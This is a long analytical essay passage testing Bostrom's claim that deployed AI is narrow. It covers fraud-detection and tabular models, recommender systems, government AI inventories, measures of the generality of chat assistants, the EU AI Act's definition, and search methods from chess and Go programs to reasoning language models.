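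Pretrained tabular models are much stronger competitors. Developers train them on many tables, often synthetic ones. The trained model then reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, found that these models and other neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. By September 2026, a pretrained model from Prior Labs led that benchmark. According to the company's own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model scored 130 rating points above AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models. That gap corresponds to winning about 68% of head-to-head comparisons. Two months later, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reported first place for a rival model on eight benchmarks.

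These models are less narrow than a fraud detector in one respect, since the same network can predict house prices or diagnoses without retraining, but it can still only fill in a column of a table.

Fraud data are also the kind that pretrained tabular models handle worst. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study by Prior Labs and several universities, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Pretrained tabular models were best, or level with the best, on 70% of them. Trees and conventional neural networks did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on "grouped" data, where the test cases come from a source absent from the training data, such as a new country. Both of Wu's training sets exceed 350,000 payments, and a large payment company has far more. Prior Labs has since narrowed the gap, but in its own report tuned conventional networks still do better on large tables.

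Tree-based models are also faster than pretrained ones. In *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), XGBoost made predictions for whole batches of test cases in 5 to 19 milliseconds. An earlier TabPFN model typically took about 2,100 times as long, and the pretrained models' gains in accuracy were mostly under one percentage point. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) found a smaller difference in speed. On a standard collection of classification tasks, XGBoost took less than 0.3 seconds to train and predict, while two pretrained models took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds and performed slightly better.

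*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) notes that tree models remain common in payment fraud detection because they are fast and perform well. It leaves the scoring to such a model and uses a language model to explain to analysts why two similar payments received different scores.

### Language-model designs inside recommenders

Recommendation companies have rebuilt their systems on designs taken from language models. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes one example, HSTU, which is Meta's variant of the transformer. HSTU treats a user's past actions as a sequence, like the words of a sentence, and predicts what comes next. It chooses candidates by predicting the next item, and ranks them by predicting what the user will do with each.

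Meta (2025) trained GEM, an advertising model designed like a language model, on thousands of graphics processors and uses it to improve smaller models throughout its advertising system. Running GEM for every advertisement would presumably cost too much.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, replaced the separate stages of its recommendation system with one model, OneRec, that generates recommendations directly. Deng and colleagues report a 1.6% increase in watch time. In a later test, on feeds with 400 million daily users, *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) found that the model alone only matched the old system. With a second model to select among its outputs, time spent in the app rose by 0.54% on the main feed and 1.24% on a lighter version, and the company regards a 0.1% increase as significant. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of the old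 system's, partly because the stages no longer have to pass data to one another, so a design taken from language models can be cheaper than the narrow components it replaces.

Netflix started from an openly available language model. Li and colleagues trained it on Netflix data, then trained it again to rank titles from a written summary of each member's viewing history. To reduce computation, they shortened the text from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700 and had the model score the whole catalogue in one pass, without generating text. In the second round of training, it needed about one fortieth as many labelled examples as the existing ranking model. It ranked titles 1.6% better on stored data. In a four-week trial on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's core metric rose by 0.006%, a tiny gain but statistically significant at that scale. The larger benefit is probably the engineering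 work Netflix saves on features and custom designs.

The new recommenders are somewhat broader than the old ones, but only within recommendation. Kuaishou's *OneMall* (2026) applies one design to product listings, short videos and live streams, but leaves a shared network for several services to future work. Netflix's engineers had to make their model less general. According to Li and colleagues, ready-made language models recommended too many famous titles and invented titles that Netflix did not have, so the team restricted the output to scores for the catalogue. In its present form, the model can't answer a question about a film's plot. Engineers also have to keep retraining it as new titles are released and tastes shift. The second round of training improved rankings by 35–50% when the underlying model was fresh, and by about 80% two weeks later, when that model had gone out of date.

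## General-purpose assistants: how general they are and how much of deployment they make up

Bostrom wrote that essentially all AI systems in use were narrow, and bleed detectors, film recommenders and fraud models fit that description. But he wrote this eight years before chat assistants became popular. Whether it holds in 2026 depends on how much of deployed AI these assistants make up and how general they are.

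### What federal agencies use AI for

Few registers cover every kind of AI. The broadest official one is probably the US federal inventory, for which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to describe each of their uses of AI every year. The 2025 edition, which OMB completed in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. The 2023 edition had 710, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

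Part of this growth comes from fuller reporting, not greater use. A spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave this explanation for the rise in NASA's entries from 18 to 425 in one year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 deployed or piloted uses, about half the total. Most of the rest are still in preparation, and agencies have retired some.

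Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, sorted the entries by technology and purpose. Analytical AI makes predictions from data, perceptual AI recognises things in images, and generative AI produces text, images or code. Castellacci could sort only 1,140 entries. Many others lacked information, and the study excluded those that agencies had labelled "natural language processing" or "agentic AI", since neither label corresponds to a single technology.

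| Purpose (% of sorted entries) | Analytical | Perceptual | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the agency more efficient | 26.9 | 13.4 | 31.5 |
| Serving the public | 2.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Research | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| All purposes | 46.6 | 16.5 | 36.9 |

Analytical and perceptual uses make up 63% of the sorted entries, which is a majority but far from "essentially all". Most of them are presumably narrow, because people train a predictive model or an image recogniser for a particular job. Even if none of the unsorted entries involved generative AI, the roughly 420 generative uses would be about 12% of the inventory. The generative share has also risen quickly. At eleven agencies, the congressional auditor GAO found 32 generative uses out of 571 in 2023 (6%) and 282 out of 1,110 in 2024 (25%).

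The mix differs by field. Das and colleagues found that classical machine learning (older methods such as decision trees) made up 70% of science entries and more than half of cybersecurity entries. Generative AI made up more than half of the entries in information technology and human resources. Computer vision was most common in health and law enforcement. Agencies seem to use narrow methods to make predictions from measurements and images, and generative ones for office work.

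However, a generative entry is not necessarily a general-purpose assistant. Castellacci describes a private-sector case in which the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of KPMG's records on moving software to new systems. Coding errors fell by half without KPMG training a new model. The finished tool has one job, but the model inside it could do many others without retraining, so whether the system is narrow depends on whether one classifies the tool or the model.

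A stricter count would include only entries that name a general assistant. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, or 3% of the inventory, and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude.

These figures are low partly because of the reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists twenty common uses that an agency may report once for all its offices. They include drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, which are among the main uses of chat assistants. An agency could give a chatbot to its entire staff without adding an individual entry. Some narrow systems can be left out of the individual entries too, since the list also includes unlocking phones by face recognition and planning routes with a map application. Das and colleagues found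 that, in the separate file for these common uses, 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot and 87% used commercial AI to summarise long reports.

So Copilot accounts for 3% of federal AI if one counts individual entries and reaches 82% of agencies if one counts those.

### Counting firms and people

Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, surveys companies with at least ten employees. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The most common use was analysing written text (11.8% of all companies), followed by generating images, video or audio (9.5%), generating language (8.8%) and converting speech to text (7.2%). A company could report several uses.

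About 44% of the companies that use AI generate language with it. This is only a rough guide to how many have an assistant, because the survey covers technologies rather than products. The list in Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) includes text mining, image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. A company that uses a chat assistant to sort customer complaints would report text mining, and so would a company with a classifier built for that purpose.

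Estimates of AI adoption can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the technology. Castellacci cites an estimate that 7% of American firms use AI to produce goods or services, but 17% use it in any business function. A European Commission survey reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) put AI use among small and mid-sized companies at 42%. That survey also asked about "algorithmic management", which includes software for scheduling or monitoring staff and need not involve AI.

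Assistants look more important when we count the people who use them. According to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, about a fifth of Europeans aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, and about 40% of those aged 16 to 24 use it for learning. In the United States, an OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. There are 24 such agencies, so at least 190,000 employees had access.

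But these are people who knowingly use AI. Many more encounter it without noticing when a bank screens a card payment or an app chooses the next video. Kuaishou's feeds alone have 400 million daily users. If we count everyone a system affects, narrow AI probably still reaches more people than assistants do.

Narrow AI is also in the majority if we count trained models. A single recommendation platform may run thousands of them, while a few general-purpose models serve many agencies and companies. Bostrom's statement is therefore closest to true when applied to models, but it was outdated by 2024 at the latest for the uses that organisations report.

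### How broad the assistants are

That conclusion holds only if the models behind chat assistants are general enough to count as an exception. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on the ten abilities, and the scores show which of those abilities the models cover.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
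| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4's points came mostly from knowledge and language. Two years later, GPT-5 had gained 30 points, 19 of them in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It had some ability in every area except storing long-term memories, the tenth. Tests of this include recalling the gist of a story later and applying a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder. Retrieval, which includes a test of whether the model invents facts, didn't improve.

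In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website. The 57% therefore describes a model more than a year old, and there is no comparable figure for its successors.

ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games and no instructions, is a more recent measure. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

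Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning new tasks, these results are the best evidence so far that the models are becoming more general. They call for some caution because Astra scored 30 points higher when people adapted the setup around it, and under Kriuk's definition, adaptation by people doesn't count towards a system's generality. Even so, a score of 70% or more on the standard setup is far above the 1% scored in the spring.

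Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% against that standard, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

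A narrow system could not average 82% on a varied set of professional tasks. The models' failure to ever meet the standard is a shortcoming for an employer, but it is weak evidence against generality, because most educated adults would presumably fail these tasks too. The test compares the models with specialists, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with a well-educated adult.

### Krakauer's general factor

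Psychologists have another way to measure general intelligence, based on correlations between test scores rather than a sum of abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to language models, using benchmarks as the mental tests. It covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, although developers and testers had published only 42% of the possible scores.

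A general factor is the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between the test-takers. Its strength is the share of the total variance it accounts for. If *K* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, that share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

For four unrelated tests (r = 0), this gives 25%, so the factor explains no more than any single test would. For four tests that correlate at 0.9, it gives 92.5%, so one number per model captures nearly everything the four tests measure.

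Krakauer divided the models into four periods and calculated the factor for each, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
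| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

A single general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. Krakauer attributes the fall in this share among AI models, from 92% to 64%, to specialisation. In 2023, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger, which raised all the scores together. Reasoning models then improved more in mathematics and science than in general knowledge. To look for such specialisation, Krakauer removed the general factor from the scores of 19 models on five tests. Scores on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions still tended to rise and fall together, as did scores on school arithmetic and programming.

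Four models are far too few to establish the fall, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship between the tests, including the strong correlation of 2023. Four models can also differ in at most three independent ways, so the general factor would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were pure noise.

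Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release and recalculated the share on the same four tests each time. It stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%, so the pooled data do not show a collapse either.

The figures for single periods may also have fallen because the tests had become too easy. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so the correlations drop even if no model has specialised. Pooling the periods has the opposite effect, because combining weak early models with strong later ones makes any two tests correlate. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the general factor's share on the five tests fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time accounts for some of the general factor but not most of it.

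More fundamentally, the study cannot settle how general an assistant is because the factor describes differences within a group of models, not the range of any one of them. If a series of models could do only these four tests, and each was a little better than the last at all four, their general factor would be close to 100% even though every one of them was narrow.

### Where EU law draws the line

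The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", so legislators had to define the term before researchers had agreed on a definition. Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

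This does not tell a company how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission (2025) suggested a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, that is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text:

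10²³ = 6 × 10⁹ × D,

which gives D ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion tokens.

The threshold is only an indication. The guidelines give examples of models that fall outside the definition even if their training exceeds it, such as models built only to transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast the weather or play games. A transcription model generates text, so it can meet both parts of the Commission's test, but it still doesn't count because it does only one kind of task. Aidoc's foundation model for body scans would presumably also be excluded, however much computing power went into it. A model below the threshold can count if it is unusually versatile.

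European law thus classifies models as general-purpose by their breadth and uses computing power as evidence of it. Its threshold for breadth is low, since a model with a billion weights is tiny by current standards and nobody would call it AGI. The models behind all the major chat assistants far exceed that threshold. They remain general-purpose in law even when a customer uses them for one narrow job, as KPMG did, because the definition applies regardless of how a company markets the model.

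### Are language models narrow?

Text-based chat is a channel through which people can ask for many different tasks, such as a translation, a tax calculation or a working program. Some authors still describe every existing AI system as narrow. IBM's explainer *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* (2023) calls narrow AI the only type that exists, and includes ChatGPT on the grounds that it is limited to the single task of text-based chat. This confuses the channel with the task, like calling a lawyer narrow for giving all their advice by letter.

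One better argument for the same conclusion is Kriuk's point about retraining, which GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories supports. An employee who forgot every correction overnight would be hard to train for a new job, however much they knew on the first day. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from the same scores, that current AI systems are "narrower than well-educated humans overall" but far smarter on some specific tasks. "Narrower" here is a matter of degree and does not put an assistant in the same class as a spam filter.

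In 2023, Morris and colleagues rejected the view that all current AI systems are narrow, rating chat assistants "Emerging AGI". Krakauer misreports this rating, writing that they placed current systems in "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. In their table, the "Competent" label applies to language models only for a few tasks, which is consistent with rating the models as general at a low level of performance.

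In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that AI already has general intelligence. They say critics ask more of machines than of people. Everyone makes mistakes and no one is competent in every field, yet we still consider people generally intelligent. They also argue that an intelligent system doesn't have to resemble a human being. They would judge a machine as we judge one another, by inferring intelligence from the breadth and quality of what it does.

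This is a good answer to critics who point to a model's mistakes or to a subject it handles badly, but it is less convincing on memory. People differ in what they know, but almost all healthy adults can learn from yesterday's experience, so a critic who asks the same of a machine is not holding it to a higher standard. Chen and colleagues can reply that a person with severe amnesia may still reason well about many subjects, and that we would still call that person intelligent. That reply is sound about intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system with a similar memory deficit could do the full range of things a healthy adult can, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by AGI.

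Much of the dispute is therefore about which word to use for a system with great breadth, uneven depth and poor long-term memory. "Narrow" is the least suitable, because it would group such a system with a bleed detector. It is harder to say whether "AGI" fits, partly because the best evidence is out of date. Nobody appears to have published scores on all ten abilities for a 2026 model. A new memory score would be especially informative.

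## Chess and Go programs: search

Bostrom's second claim is that many narrow systems contain components a general system might use. Checking it means tracing where engineers later used each kind of component. Search has the longest record. Programmers refined it for half a century in programs that could only play a board game.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A chess program can't follow most games to their end, so it looks a certain distance ahead and scores the positions it reaches there. The score comes from an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is for the program, for instance by comparing the two sides' pieces. The program then works backwards by a rule called minimax. It assumes that it will always pick the move with the highest value, and that its opponent will always pick the move with the lowest:

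V(s) = max V(s′) when the program is to move,

V(s) = min V(s′) when the opponent is to move,

where s is a position and s′ stands for every position one move later. At the edge of the search, V(s) is simply the evaluation.

Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the six resulting positions have these scores, measured in pawns:

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Minimax value |
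|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +8 | +1 |
| C | +4 | +6 | +4 |

The program plays C. Move B leads to the highest score in the table, but a sensible opponent would never allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program examines C first and finds that it is worth +4. The first reply to A then gives +3. The opponent can therefore hold A to +3 or less, whatever the second reply gives, so the program drops A without looking further. It drops B after one reply for the same reason, and has then examined four positions instead of six. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves, and taking them alphabetically would have required five positions.

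With b moves at every turn and a search d half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's move), plain minimax examines bᵈ positions. Alpha-beta with the best possible ordering examines

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Six half-moves therefore make 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions, and ideal pruning leaves 35³ + 35³ − 1, or about 86,000. Put differently, pruning lets a program look nearly twice as far ahead for the same effort. Real programs can't know the ideal order in advance, but rules of thumb such as trying captures first get them fairly close to it. The count still grows exponentially with depth, so pruning delays Bostrom's combinatorial explosion and does not prevent it.

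In a chess program, the rules, the evaluation function and the tricks for ordering moves are specific to chess, but the minimax and alpha-beta algorithms are not.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine ran alpha-beta search on 480 purpose-built chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Its evaluation function, designed and largely tuned by hand, recognised some 8,000 features of a position.

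At that speed, the machine can search about 23 billion positions in three minutes. By the formulas above, that is enough for a depth of between six and seven half-moves without pruning, and between twelve and thirteen with ideal pruning. The builders reported an average depth of about twelve, and the machine searched much further along forcing lines.

Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts, though many people had expected that only a machine with general intelligence could play chess so well. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about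 poetry. These expectations were based on human players, who draw on planning, judgement and years of study to play well. Deep Blue didn't need most of these. Chollet later described this mistake of interpreting a program's skill as one would a person's.

Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that most computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs and were dismayed by the victory. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people play. They were right about how people play but had generality nearly backwards, since the search could be used for other games and the hand-made chess knowledge could not. DeepMind's paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the chess programs of this tradition as so closely tuned to their domain that applying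 them to other problems would take significant human effort.

### AlphaGo and its successors

This approach worked poorly for Go. A player has about 250 moves to choose from, so looking six half-moves ahead means considering some 240 trillion positions. Worse, nobody managed to write a good evaluation function, because all stones are alike and a stone's value depends on patterns that may stretch across the whole board.

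From about 2006, Go programmers relied on Monte Carlo tree search. It builds the search tree one simulated line of play at a time, mostly exploring moves that have done well so far. To score a new position, early versions played random games from it to the end and counted the wins. These versions played well enough to beat amateurs.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. One, trained first on human games, identified promising moves, and the other estimated who would win. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, two years after Bostrom had suggested that a program might beat the champion in about a decade. AlphaGo Zero (2017) merged the two networks into one and dropped the random playouts and the human games. Its network takes a position s and returns a probability for each move and a single number v, the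 expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Each simulation starts from the position on the board. At every step down the tree, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked. The second favours moves that the network likes but the search has barely tried.

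For example, suppose c = 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move X was chosen in 80 of them and has an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.5, so its total is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.61. Move Y was chosen in 19 and has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.65. The next simulation follows Y, even though X has the better average. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages of all the moves on the path. After the last simulation, the program normally plays the move it chose in the most simulations.

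Search also supplies the training data. The program plays against itself, and after each game the training program adjusts the network to reduce

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

leaving aside a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game, p(a) is the network's probability for a move, and π(a) is the share of simulations that the search gave it. The second term has the same form as the penalty for predicting text, but the target is the verdict of a search instead of the next word. Because the search usually chooses better than the network alone, the network improves by imitating it, and an improved network makes the next search stronger. According to Google DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and went on to beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

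*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) also reports how strong the network was without search, when it played its most probable move. The paper's ratings, given below, use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee (the version that beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (the version that beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
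| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

Removing search lowered the program's rating by more than 2,100 points. The network alone still played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search, so the network had learned much of what search used to provide. The test does not measure what learning could achieve without any search, because the network had learned from millions of searches during training.

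AlphaZero applied the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that, given only the rules, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in these games and in Go within 24 hours and beat a champion program in each. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the difference by selecting better positions to examine, though it also ran on more powerful hardware.

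MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also worked without being given the rules. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move would change those numbers and what reward would follow, and a third suggests moves and estimates the result. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, for which it had no usable set of rules.

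### A general method that produces narrow players

The name AlphaZero refers to both an algorithm and the networks it produces. The algorithm worked for three games with almost no changes, but each trained network plays only one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In fact, it cannot play Go at all without alterations, because AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each way a piece might move, and its Go network has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

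All of these players are narrow by the everyday definition, since people have to set up and train a new network for each game. The method for building them, however, had become general enough to carry over from one game to another. Other methods have also carried over between narrow systems. Stockfish kept alpha-beta search but in 2020 replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. DeepMind adapted MuZero to decide how to compress YouTube videos, which saved about 4% of the data on average. None of these examples put search into a system that can do many kinds of task.

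### Tree search in language models

The obvious way to do that was to treat writing an answer as a game, with reasoning steps as the moves and a correct solution as the win. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing R1, one of the first reasoning models whose makers explained in detail how they trained it. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists the experiment among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The team had the model split its answers into steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps with a second network to judge them, and trained both networks on the results, much as AlphaGo Zero trained on its own searches.

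DeepSeek gave two reasons for the failure. The first was the number of ways a text can continue. A chess player has a few dozen moves to choose from, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, just two tokens allow ten billion continuations, more than six half-moves of chess do. DeepSeek therefore limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, and the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second reason was that the search depends on a network that estimates whether a half-finished argument is going well, and DeepSeek found such a network very hard to train. Tree search did help a finished model choose better answers, but it did not produce the cycle of improvement that had worked for Go.

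A simpler method did. For its model R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a language model with no training in following instructions and went straight to reinforcement learning, with an automatic check of the final answers. Each answer got a score relative to the group of answers to the same problem,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. There is no tree and no network to judge unfinished work. On a mathematics competition for American school students, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved at a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

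This method still draws on the Go programs, since the model improves on its own attempts and the only feedback is the final result. Some search also remains, in the loose sense of trying many solutions and keeping the best. When R1-Zero wrote 64 answers to each problem and gave the most common one, its score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%.

Later systems have used more elaborate searches in tasks where a program can check the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs by a method derived from AlphaZero. The company's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a computer program, runs each version, and builds on those that score best. It improved part of the software for training Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a modest example of service in development, in Bostrom's sense. In these systems, ordinary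 software around the language model carries out the search. DeepSeek's objection about judging unfinished work is much weaker when a program can test every candidate.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A network might also learn to search without an engineer programming it to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for learned search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off Leela's external search and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes the words of a text.

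They had three kinds of evidence. First, they replaced some of the network's internal values with values from a different position and measured how much its choice of move changed. Replacing the values stored at squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect. Second, they found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Third, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values alone. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela found a single best line.

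The replacement experiment is stronger evidence than the probe because it shows that the network uses the information, not only that the information is present. However, the researchers selected tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the sample favoured finding look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers more than one line, but the behaviour varied strongly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles on which Leela ends up favouring a wrong move, and concluded that habits learned in training can override what the look-ahead has found.

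There is less evidence for language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects the rhyme for a line before it starts writing the line. This is a simple form of looking ahead, but not a search through a tree of alternatives. Even if training does produce something like search in these models, no one took it from a chess program, so it is weaker evidence for Bostrom's claim.

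### How well general-purpose models play chess

Chess allows a direct comparison between general-purpose models and programs built only to play chess. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions, held a tournament in which chat models played from text alone, without tools. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* puts the winner, OpenAI's o3, at an estimated 1686 on the human scale, the level of an ordinary club player, and says the main championship for chess engines requires a rating of about 3000 to enter. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave a harsher assessment, in which o3 on its low-effort setting was the only model to do better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is 611.

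Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran a larger competition among eleven models, with 40 games for each pair. Each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it had three more tries, and it lost the game if all three failed. On a scale that sets the weakest model at zero, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1325, o3 1009 and GPT-5.2 933, so Gemini could expect about 86% of the points against o3. The models were roughly equal in the opening and differed more later. The weaker models needed more than five retries in a typical game, and only 10–20% of those retries came in the first half, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings.

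In the same paper, the models also played poker, and their ranking changed. GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall. Skill at chess therefore does not indicate broader strategic ability, even in a general-purpose model.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, on the website ChessBenchLLM, has more recent figures, from November 2026. Its ratings are comparable with those of people who play slow games on Lichess, a free chess site. The table shows them beside engine ratings from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which uses a standard list of computer programs.

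| Player | Type | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Engine | 3652 | Computer list |
| Leela Chess Zero | Engine | 3444 | Computer list |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General-purpose | 2243 | Lichess, slow games |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 1996 | Lichess, slow games |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 1867 | Lichess, slow games |

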